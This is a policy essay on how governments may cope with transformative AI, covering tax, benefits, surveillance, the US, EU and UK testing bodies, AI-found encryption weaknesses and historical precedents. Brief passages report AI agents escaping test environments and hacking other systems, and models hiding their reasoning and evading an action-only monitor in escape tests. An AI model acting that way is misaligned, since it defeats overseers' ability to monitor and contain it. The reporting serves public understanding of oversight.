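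High-impact systems are supposed to have testing, monitoring and a way to appeal. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts only 16 with an appeal process. The real number may be higher, because about seven in ten agencies gave no answer about each safeguard. But citizens cannot use an appeal process that nobody has announced.

### Better audits, benefit decisions and rules

AI can help tax departments detect evasion, but officials still have to act on what it finds. Bullock and colleagues cite a field study by Barwahwala, Mahajan and others of a model for detecting bogus firms in Delhi. These firms exist only on paper and help real businesses evade tax. Inspectors visited firms the model had flagged and confirmed that they did not exist, but the tax department then acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up. The model could raise the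 share collected in the revenue identity only if officials cancelled the firms' registrations and pursued the money.

The US tax service already automates many audits of people who claim a tax credit for low-paid workers, partly because their returns are simple enough to check with fixed rules. This contributes to a high audit rate for poor families, especially Black single mothers. Bullock and colleagues hope that more capable AI could analyze the complicated returns of rich taxpayers and shift audits toward them. But rich taxpayers can buy the same AI, and the government would still have to choose to audit them.

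Caputo divides administrative work into three types and expects AI to help most with large numbers of similar decisions, such as disability claims. An agency can also measure its error rate on these decisions by rechecking a random sample. If reviewers recheck 1,000 out of a million decisions and find 50 mistakes, the true error rate is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%. They can repeat the check whenever the software changes. Appeals are a less reliable measure, because many people who receive a wrong decision never appeal.

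Technical rules are harder. The United States took three years to change a single number in its limit on fine particles in the air. Officials had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page explanation. AI could sort the comments and help judges find the assumptions that matter, but opponents can use it to add thousands of pages of objections. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system they use and that courts defer to agencies that audit their systems properly. AI can help least when a decision depends on values, such as how much cost is acceptable to prevent one death. Agencies can't learn what the public wants from faster analysis, and large numbers of AI-generated comments could make it harder to find out.

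### Surveillance

Easier monitoring has strengthened governments before. Hammond cites research by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso that used the gradual spread of railroads and telegraph lines in the United States between 1817 and 1905 to study their effect on the federal bureaucracy. Where politicians could more easily monitor distant officials, the bureaucracy grew and depended less on personal trust. The Qing emperors never solved the agency problem of controlling distant officials, and AI that reads every transaction and report could reduce it much further.

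Governments can also use the same tools to watch citizens. Until now, people have had to review camera footage, which limited how many laws the police could enforce. Software that can review all the footage removes that limit. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla, which in 2022 had to recall driving software that rolled through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do this, and police usually ignore it. A state able to punish every such offence would have more enforcement capacity, but many laws are tolerable only because officials enforce them selectively. Legislators would need to rewrite those laws, but a government that wanted to silence its critics could leave them in place and choose whom to charge.

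AI can help people hide from the state as well as help the state watch them. It can create false identities and complicated financial structures, and billions of automated transactions could make the important ones harder to find. Wealthy firms and organized criminals can probably hide better than ordinary people, so surveillance may increase the state's power over those who were already least able to resist it.

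### Would a state still serve people it did not need?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) raises a problem that would remain even if AI worked exactly as governments wanted. States serve their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight. If AI did these jobs and taxes on AI funded the government, citizens would lose much of their bargaining power, even if they kept the vote. This could happen without a coup or an AI rebellion, because each ministry or company would replace people when AI was cheaper or better, and people would lose influence as a side effect.

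Historical cases lend this argument some support. The janissaries could make a sultan execute his treasurer because the sultan needed soldiers, and Charles I could not collect ship money once taxpayers and local officials stopped cooperating. Bullock and colleagues cite work by Van Noort, who argues that factory employment encouraged democracy because industrial workers could organize more easily and were harder to suppress. Soldiers and tax officials could not strike if their work were automated, so a government could have very high state capacity while neglecting most of the population.

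Oil states are the usual comparison. A government funded by oil can buy support and pay for police without taxing citizens much, so it has less reason to give them a say. The political scientist Michael Ross (2001) found that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods, in some cases from before they produced oil, and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian. Countries that were already likely to be authoritarian may have depended more on oil. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the harm to democracy appears from about 1980, after many governments had nationalized their oil industries and could keep the profits.

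Norway had elections, courts and an effective tax service before it found large amounts of oil, and its government has remained democratic. This suggests that it matters whether institutions come before the wealth, and a country that had similar institutions before AI profits arrived might keep them too. Governments also spend heavily on pensioners who no longer work, largely because pensioners vote.

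Neither example fully rebuts Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Norwegians still do most of their country's work and pay taxes on their wages, and the state needs the work of pensioners' children and former colleagues. Oil replaced part of the government's revenue, but AI could also replace the officials, soldiers and workers whose refusal to cooperate has limited governments in the past.

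## How able are governments to oversee AI now?

A government that wants to limit what AI companies do has to find out what their newest models can do. The United States (US), the European Union (EU) and the United Kingdom (UK) have each given this work to a specialist office. The US has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. The EU has the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and the UK has the AI Security Institute.

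Each office needs money, skilled staff, access to models, legal power and enough independence to report bad news. The EU has the strongest legal powers, and the UK has the best public record of finding flaws. The US government has the closest contact with the companies, but much of that contact bypasses CAISI.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $15 million for CAISSI (fiscal year 2026) | Paid from the EU budget | Roughly $80–90 million (2026) |
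| Skilled staff | Probably a few dozen at CAISSI (2026) | More than 140 planned for all of the AI Office's work (2024) | More than three times CAISSI's number (mid-2026) |
| Access to models | Voluntary; up to 30 days for some models (order of June 2026) | Commission can demand it (since August 2, 2026) | Voluntary (2026) |
| Legal power | None for CAISSI; other officials can use export controls (2026) | Can restrict sales and impose fines (since August 2, 2026) | None for the institute (2026) |
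| Independence | Model reports halted (June 2026); informal reporting to the White House (November 2026) | Part of the Commission, which also promotes AI (2024) | Part of the government; still publishes research (December 2026) |

### One American unit with three names

CAISSI began in 2023, under President Joe Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that writes civilian technical standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it to focus more on national security and foreign models. By October 2026 it had its present name, which includes "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI.

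NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the unit's duties, which include making voluntary agreements with AI companies and testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The same officials who look for these dangers in American models must also help guard American technology against foreign regulation that the US considers burdensome.

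The unit has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). In November the Associated Press reported that the unit still had no permanent leader and that the head of NIST was filling in. The same story reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

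According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the administration stopped the unit from publishing model assessments in June, but the halt may not have covered all models. NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, so either the order came after that assessment or it did not apply to foreign models. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had removed a web page about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation.

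Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to its science director, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Both stories rely on unnamed sources.

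Critics fear the White House could soften or bury any of CAISSI's findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the unit more attention and money. Both could happen, but if CAISSI stopped publishing its reports, outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone had softened them.

### What would adequate testing cost?

Congress gave the unit up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. The unit also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, includes half of the loan in its total of about $15 million for the year. The Associated Press counts only the $10 million from Congress.

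NIST's page gives no staff number for CAISI, but the unit's budget limits its size. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, the $15 million budget would pay for 42 people if CAISI bought no computing and hired no contractors. Cheaper staff, or people on loan from other agencies, could raise the number somewhat.

| Annual budget | Millions of dollars |
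|---|---|
| CAISSI, fiscal year 2026, including half of the loan | 15 |
| Ceiling in a House bill, mid-2026 | 20 |
| IFP's estimate for a limited unit | 26 |
| White House request for fiscal year 2027 | 27 |
| IFP's estimate for a fully equipped unit | 84 |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | roughly 80–90 |
| Federation of American Scientists' estimate of need | 67–155 |

Two comparisons imply the British figure. The Associated Press says CAISSI's $10 million is about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, which would be around $80 million. Transformer says the UK institute has almost six times CAISSI's $15 million, or a little under $90 million.

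The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a unit with 80 to 150 technical staff and $155–275 million to set it up. Some tests require a full copy of a model, which a foreign government might try to steal, so the Federation wants the unit to have its own highly secure computers. IFP's plan would spend mostly on staff, and its formula leaves only about $6 million of the $84 million for computing.

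Both organizations want the unit to grow, and IFP checked its staffing estimates against the UK institute, so the similar totals are not independent evidence. Still, the limited unit IFP describes would cost $11 million more than CAISI has, yet it could run only basic tests and would have little capacity to work with companies. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who works on AI bills, thinks the unit needs close to $100 million a year.

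Lawmakers tried to increase the unit's funding in June. The AI Security and Innovation Act would give the unit a permanent basis in law, but House procedure limited its funding to $20 million. The White House requested $27 million, but officials prepared that request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, two models that were much better at cyberattacks than their predecessors.

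### Who decided on Mythos, Fable and GPT 5.6?

More money would not have given CAISSI a say in the government's biggest AI decisions in 2026. The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT 5.6 before approving it. CAISSI appears to have tested the blocked Anthropic model only days before it went offline, and officials had briefed Fall on what the model could do. But Transformer attributes the outcome to competition among advisers, cabinet members and business leaders to influence the president. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access.

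No law required these officials to consult CAISI or to explain why they disagreed with it. They may have had good reasons, and elected governments often overrule their experts. The controls also show that the US government had enough power over AI companies to take a leading company's models off the market, but its main technical office had little influence over when to do so.

A June 2026 executive order created another route for testing and gave much of the authority to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes the process. Security agencies design classified tests of a model's hacking ability. If a model meets the threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before the first "trusted partners", such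 as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive the model. The director of the NSA sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake.

AI developers can refuse testing, and the public cannot see the tests. CBS News reported that by September 10 the White House had not released a voluntary testing framework it had finalized in August. Later that month Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact but did not say how his administration would monitor it. In October he put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which also includes Bessent and Vice President JD Vance (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

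### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals to replace this voluntary system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main feature | When it would start |
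|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations and blocking powers, but no binding federal safety standards | Not law as of December 4, 2026 |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Not law as of December 4, 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability when models harm third parties in unintended ways | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

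The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. If Congress passed it in January 2027 and the 18-month period started then, most of its measures would begin in July 2028. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 all came out in 2026, so the first models evaluated would probably be several generations newer than those that prompted the bill.

A new regulator would also struggle to stay independent, because Congress can no longer protect regulators' leaders from dismissal as it once did at the Interstate Commerce Commission. Congress could still require the regulator to publish its findings, which would make political interference easier to notice.

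### The European Commission can demand access

The EU already has most of the legal powers that these bills would create. Its AI Act has placed duties on companies that sell general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The Commission can begin by requesting documents. If these are not enough to judge whether a company has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU, it can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can then order the company to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw the model.

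The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) gives the penalty:

**maximum fine = the larger of 3% of worldwide annual turnover and €15 million**

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe €600 million, while one with a turnover of €200 million could owe €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover.

The EU's staffing is harder to judge. When the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, but only some of them would examine models. The total included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office also promotes AI research and adoption. The power to demand source code is of limited use without people who know what to look for, although outside experts could supply some of that expertise.

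The first big test may come soon. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

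Some lawyers argue that these incidents fall outside the AI Act because it exempts research. If they are right, the Commission could inspect a model that Europeans can buy but might have no authority over a more dangerous one that a company is still testing. An investigation could also bring the Commission into conflict with the US government, since CAISI's duties include resisting foreign regulation.

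### What the UK can do without legal power

The UK's AI Security Institute has no regulatory powers either, and companies choose whether to let it test their models. Even so, the documents published with OpenAI's GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISSI. This is good evidence that the UK institute's testers are useful to the companies. The lack of CAISSI findings is weaker evidence against CAISSI, because the companies choose what to include and the US government may want some findings kept secret.

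The institute also has more influence inside its own government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as interim director. These ties help its findings reach people who can act on them, but they also mean it is not independent of ministers. A future government could therefore restrict its publications, as the Trump administration restricted CAISI's.

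For now, the UK institute publishes unwelcome results. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that new models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which testers read for signs of bad intentions. The models are also better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when testers ask them to. In one set of tests, where researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute does not think other methods can fully replace reading a model's reasoning yet, so testing next year's models may require a larger budget than testing last year's did.

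### The weaknesses that two companies found in encryption

In late 2026 governments had to respond to a discovery that AI companies made first. On December 5 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found the weaknesses in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

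The US government had already issued a public warning on December 2, when the NSA and two other agencies stated that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics to withstand future quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA also told these operators to find and remove several encryption methods, some of which websites widely use.

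| Who | How they learned of the weaknesses | What they said in public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Found them with unreleased models | The weaknesses exist, but no algorithms or methods |
| US government | The companies reported them | No immediate and widespread threat, but upgrade quickly |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | The US told it through classified channels | The discovery is "new" and "valid" |
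| Independent cryptographers | Clues in official guidance, and unnamed sources | Competing guesses about which algorithms are affected |

The British confirmation matters because it came from outside the US government and the companies. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, would not name the algorithms. When asked who had found the weaknesses, he referred questions to the NSA. He did not say whether his own experts had checked the mathematics or accepted the NSA's judgement.

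Governments could therefore establish that the weaknesses were real, but judging the danger was harder. The NSA and its partners made their assessment "in consultation with these technology companies", so the public cannot tell how much of it came from government experts. The companies say they reported their discoveries promptly, but they are withholding the exact dates they made them, so nobody outside can calculate the delay. Officials have even less chance of learning about a discovery that a company keeps to itself.

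People who had to protect ordinary websites received little help. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) compared the NSA's new guidance with its older advice. He inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common way of securing web connections, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, but that RSA, another common method, might be safe for a while. The head of Cloudflare, which protects many websites, said the company had been briefed and advised people to assume that both methods were affected.

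NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, issued one short statement on December 3 (NIST, 2026). *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that the statement named no algorithms. It expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards, but seemed to be referring to a separate paper that Anthropic had published on November 30, and many people confused the two. That paper described a theoretical attack on the new standards, and outside cryptographers did not consider the attack a practical threat.

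There was good reason to say little, because a detailed warning could help attackers before anyone had replaced the weak encryption. But the mixed messages also did harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes falling cryptocurrency prices and security experts struggling to work out how serious the threat was. The coordinated statements on December 5 were partly an attempt to calm people down.

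Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weakness. The agency breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it could have a reason to keep a weakness secret. No public evidence shows that it did so here. It is still concerning that the oversight system gives the NSA so much authority over AI testing, because the agency with the most skill may also want to use the weaknesses it finds.

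Anthropic and OpenAI responded faster than some governments. They plan to move their systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, and the most critical ones earlier. The UK has kept its end-of-2030 deadline for its highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection.

A government can check a weakness in encryption more easily than most dangers from AI, because once a company hands over the argument, a mathematician can confirm it without using the model. Officials would need the model itself to find out whether an unreleased model would deceive its testers or escape from its test environment. CAISI and the UK institute would have to ask the company for it, and the AI Office could demand it only if the AI Act applies before release.

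## Which historical lessons apply to transformative AI?

Lessons from earlier technological shocks apply to transformative AI only if AI resembles those shocks in the ways that affected how well states coped. These include how fast the change came, who controlled the technology, whether the state could use it too, and whether officials could tax the new wealth.

| | How long it took | Who controlled the technology | Could the state use it? | Could the state tax the new wealth? |
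|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing in Germany | About 80 years for monasteries to close | Printers in many cities | Yes, but so could its critics | Princes took Church land directly |
| Industrialization in Britain | 15 to 31 years between a first law and an effective one | Many competing firms | Yes | Yes, through taxes on goods and incomes |
| Foreign warships in China | 70 years from the end of the Opium War to the fall of the Qing | Foreign governments | Slowly, and mostly in the provinces | Partly, but provinces kept much of it |
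| Foreign warships in Japan | 15 years from the American squadron to the Meiji Restoration | Foreign governments | Yes, within a few years | Partly, starting with land |
| Russia after communism | Eight years for revenue to fall by a third to a half as a share of GDP | No new technology, but managers and governors took control of firms | Does not apply | Poorly |
| AI | Possibly a few years | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese | Yes, usually by buying it | Unclear, because profits can move abroad |

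The time spans measure different things, and some include losses that happened suddenly. Duke Ulrich took a third of Württemberg's farmland from the monasteries within about a year. The range for Russia reflects uncertainty about how much revenue it started with. Gustafson estimates that all levels of Russian government together were collecting less than a quarter of GDP, counting the unofficial economy.

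AI's abilities are growing much faster than governments usually legislate. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) cites a finding by the research group METR that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, tasks become almost 11 times as long in two years. But a model's abilities can grow much faster than its effect on tax receipts or courts. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect advanced AI to spread slowly through the economy, though AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, governments may have time to pass a weak law and learn from its failure, as Parliament did with factories.

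Governments can use AI, but companies have far more computing power. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, US Central Command, a military headquarters, acquired 28 advanced AI chips for classified work in 2025. The command's chief data officer knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with comparable capacity on classified networks. Companies were building data centers with tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips at the time.

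### Would AI change the regime, as printing did?

In his essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond argues that governments exist partly because it is hard for people to bargain, gather information and check on one another separately. A technology that makes these tasks easier or harder also changes which institutions work best. Printing helped dissenters find each other, which in his account led to uprisings and civil wars. It also helped officials keep records on society, and Europe's patchwork of kingdoms turned into nation-states with armies and professional tax collectors.

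Hammond expects widely available AI to be "at least as destabilizing as the printing press". He thinks governments that hardly adapt will break up or shrink to a few core tasks, while companies and gated communities take over security, schooling and dispute resolution. His scenario for the Foundation for American Innovation ends after 2040 with three kinds of country: police states and monarchies, failed states, and open societies with strong digital governments like Estonia's. He does not expect a weaker state to make people freer. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, he said that in some cases property rights and religious freedom grew out of stronger states.

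His comparison depends on AI spreading widely, as printing did. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) notes that every major European city had a press within half a century. In 1515 Pope Leo X banned publishing books without the Church's approval, but he could not police so many printers, and Luther's writings were selling in huge numbers within five years.

Frontier AI is much more concentrated than printing was. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022. Nagar and Eaves report that the United States and China together have more than 80% of the world's AI supercomputing performance. A government can find a few enormous data centers more easily than hundreds of print shops. In 2026, the US government used export controls to take a leading company's models off the market.

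Brookings argues that AI is escaping control anyway, citing an estimate of more than 8,000 open-source generative models on one software platform in 2024. That count is weak evidence of what the models can do. More importantly, the best models that anyone can download are now only months behind the leading private ones. If that gap stays small, concentration will delay the effects Hammond describes instead of preventing them.

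If the gap widens, a powerful company may be a better precedent than the press. *Silicon Sovereigns* compares today's technology companies with the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of global trade and had its own army. The British government took over the company's territories in 1858, so even a company with an army could lose to a state. However, the people the company had ruled in India did not regain control.

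Another objection is that many rulers gained from print. Cantoni and colleagues report that Brandenburg's monasteries paid the ruler 300,000 guilders to keep their privileges, more than the yearly revenue of Hesse. They also quote the historian Henry Cohn, who found that functions once spread among several authorities became concentrated in the state. Hammond accepts that states eventually grew stronger. He claims that the regime changed, which can happen while total state capacity rises. The German precedent therefore suggests that AI could move power between authorities, but it doesn't indicate whether governments or companies would gain it.

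Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, doubts that any earlier wave of automation is a good guide to AI. Factory machines replaced some manual tasks, so people could move into work that required more thought. AI competes for that work too. Industrial Britain is therefore a less reassuring example for governments, since its revenue held up partly because mill workers spent their wages on taxed goods. Carvalho deliberately explores an extreme case, and he thinks its closest precedent is the damage colonialism did to indigenous societies.

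Similar shocks can lead to opposite results. Nagar and Eaves retell Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the Black Death, which killed 30% to 50% of Europeans and made workers scarce. Lords in eastern Europe used their power to hold wages down, and serfdom grew stronger. In the west, workers gained bargaining power and feudalism weakened. AI could make workers less scarce, so even institutions like western Europe's might not protect them.

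### Building tax collection and expertise early

Some lessons may carry over even if no single precedent fits. One is to build a new way of raising money, and the expertise to run it, before the old way fails. The Ottoman government abolished tax farming in 1839 without enough officials to replace the tax farmers, and its revenue collapsed. Berenson notes in *Creating Post-communist Tax Regimes and Measuring Tax Compliance* that Poland reformed its tax system sooner than most post-communist states and raised adequate revenue throughout.

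Meiji Japan counts against the lesson that states need to build capacity before a shock, because it built its new tax system after the old government had fallen. Poland also built much of its capacity during its crisis. Preparation helps, but a government with enough force or public consent can sometimes build what it needs after the shock begins.

To prepare for AI, a government would need a tax service that can collect more from spending and company profits before wages shrink, and officials who can test a model before an emergency. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a research center that the Commerce Department would fund and an outside organization would run. The center could avoid federal pay limits, which matter because new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the usual federal maximum and senior researchers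 at least five times as much.

A small version would employ dozens of people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the Federation points to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million. AI specialists would cost more. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee, $130 million would pay for about 370 people, with nothing left for computing.

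Recent centers of this kind took about 18 months to set up. If METR's trend continued, the tasks AI can complete would become about six times as long in that time. The Commerce Department would also have to show that it had enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work, and that expertise is part of what it lacks. Similar centers have drifted beyond their original missions, and when the Energy Department tightened its supervision of its own laboratories, critics complained of micromanagement.

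The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, wants the government itself to hire more experts. It proposes $50 million to cover a third of the salaries of 1,000 technical fellows, which implies about $150,000 each. Median pay for software engineers at AI companies is more than $500,000. The fellows would serve for one or two years, so agencies would keep losing people who had just learned how the government works.

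The institute also wants CAISI to receive $50–100 million a year and report regularly on where AI is heading. It argues that a small team could have predicted AI's demand for electricity by 2022. This is plausible, but easier to say in hindsight, because a team in 2022 would also have seen trends that later stopped. It would then have had to persuade ministers to act on the right ones.

### Giving companies a stake without letting them write the rules

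Powerful groups are more likely to support a state's finances if they lose money when the state does. Britain's bondholders and the investors in France's tax-farming company both had such a stake, but the French investors also defended one particular way of collecting taxes. The Ottoman recovery suggests that a state can also rebuild its revenue without giving elites much of a stake.

Post-communist Europe shows why the boundary between companies and the state matters. Easter's *State finances in post-communist Poland* describes a tax system that relied more on consent than coercion. In The Montreal Review, Easter writes that Russia never clearly separated public power from private wealth, and that its ministers came to depend on a few large companies.

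AI companies would have a broad stake in state capacity if they depended on well-funded courts, power grids and public customers, and paid the same taxes as other companies. A special tax on AI companies that provided most of a regulator's budget would be riskier, because the regulator would lose money whenever it restricted them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) addresses a similar problem in testing, where AI companies now evaluate their own models or choose who does. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies and decide which auditor examines which model. An auditor that earns 40% of its income from one AI company, for example, could lose that income over a harsh report if the company chooses its own auditors. The company could not punish the auditor as easily if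 the clearinghouse assigned the work.

The plan's weakness is that companies would pay the fees voluntarily. A company with something to hide could stay out unless customers, insurers or the law required an audit. Large companies might also try to influence the accreditation standards. The Federation prefers private auditors under government supervision partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, but the same political pressure could affect the clearinghouse.

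Some plans to build government expertise risk conflicts of interest. The America First Policy Institute proposes a $100 million reserve of technologists who would work for the Pentagon for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. They would bring current knowledge, but some might help choose or supervise their employers' products. The institute also wants CAISI to be a "front door" for companies seeking government help, including deregulation, while it tests their models for dangers.

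### Making commitments to outsiders

The prospect of joining the European Union may have discouraged Poland and Estonia from reversing their reforms. Russia made commitments in return for loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), but these did not remove domestic opposition. *The IMF and Russia in the 1990s* (2006) describes deputy prime ministers who wanted to use public money and central bank credit to keep factories producing, even in industries with little future. The Ottoman Empire's creditors went further than the IMF and took control of major taxes, so outside discipline can also reduce a state's fiscal capacity.

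A government could promise other countries that it will share AI test results, admit inspectors or limit certain military uses of AI. Such promises would bind a small country more easily than the United States or China. The European Union could offer Estonia membership in a rich market, but nobody can offer the two leading AI powers a comparable reward.

Earlier attempts to put powerful technologies under international control failed. *Silicon Sovereigns* describes proposals between 1920 and 1950 for an international air force and international ownership of atomic energy. Governments eventually accepted only modest oversight of aviation and atomic energy. Existing AI agreements also leave out most of the world. A United Nations body found that more than 100 countries had joined none of the most prominent agreements, while seven rich countries had joined all of them.

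Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs, considers binding global rules on many aspects of AI nearly impossible for now. A crisis could change this, as the Chernobyl accident did for nuclear safety and the 2008 financial crash did for banking. Chatham House therefore wants governments and companies to prepare in advance, because countries without a plan will have to accept rules that others write.

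Planning for a crisis costs little compared with building a laboratory, but Nagar and Eaves acknowledge that good scenario exercises take considerable time, and officials may still plan for the wrong crisis. Agreement during an emergency is also not enough if nobody can check whether countries comply. In Besley and Persson's model, governments build less capacity once a crisis has begun because they need the money to deal with it.

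### Keeping reforms in order

McKinnon warned Soviet reformers to build a tax service before giving up state property, and Russia's experience supports him. Easter describes four "fiscal traps" that made it costly for the government to reform in the opposite order. Freeing prices caused inflation that eroded tax payments. Cutting subsidies led state firms to reduce production. Private firms then grew faster than officials learned to tax them. Finally, firms passed the cost of surplus workers and welfare benefits to the government.

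A state can reform quickly, or make several reforms at once, without being ruined. Estonia freed its prices quickly and kept its state capacity, and Meiji Japan introduced several major reforms within about two years. Some of the revenue loss in post-communist countries was also hard to avoid. The IMF (1996) points out that the top income tax rate was still 90% in 1990, so governments were likely to cut it regardless of the order of their reforms.

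AI could create similar problems. Companies might replace workers with AI, leaving governments to pay for the workers' benefits and retraining while income shifts to owners who are harder to tax. A cautious government would make sure a replacement tax worked before cutting taxes on wages. It would keep experienced caseworkers until it had measured an AI system's error rate, and keep a second supplier until it could manage without the first.

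Governments have less control over the order of events with AI than Soviet reformers had. Gorbachev and Gaidar could have delayed a reform, but AI companies decide when to release most models, and their customers decide which workers to replace. The lesson therefore applies best to how the government itself uses AI and to changes in tax law.

### The case against preparing early

Governments can also waste capacity by preparing for the wrong problem. Mounk's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* introduces Ball as the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90%, but he wants governments to wait for a problem to take shape before regulating it. Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, summarizes his reason as path dependency, meaning that later rules build on earlier ones, so a mistaken early rule is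 hard to undo and might cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Ball opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 but supports its successor, SB 53.

Britain's New Poor Law relied on workhouses that could not cope with a slump in a mill town. Forecasts about AI have quickly become outdated. Carvalho notes that in 2023 Acemoglu and Simon Johnson did not expect AI to advance enough to cause mass joblessness. By 2025, Carvalho thought governments should take that outcome seriously.

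Ball's objection applies more to detailed rules than to general expertise. Suppose a detailed rule would leave a country 100 units better off if the forecast behind it is right, but 60 units worse off if the forecast is wrong. A team of testers would leave the country 30 units better off, after the team's costs, if the forecast is right. If the forecast is wrong, the team could work on something else and leave the country 10 units better off.

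**expected gain = chance the forecast is right × gain if right + chance it is wrong × gain if wrong**

| Chance that the forecast is right | Expected gain from the rule | Expected gain from the testers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −28 | 14 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 80% | 68 | 26 |

In this hypothetical example, hiring testers is worthwhile at any level of confidence in the forecast, while the rule is the better choice only if the forecast is more likely right than wrong. This result depends on the testers being able to change tasks. A laboratory with expensive equipment for one kind of test would be closer to the rule, because its value would depend more on the forecast being right.

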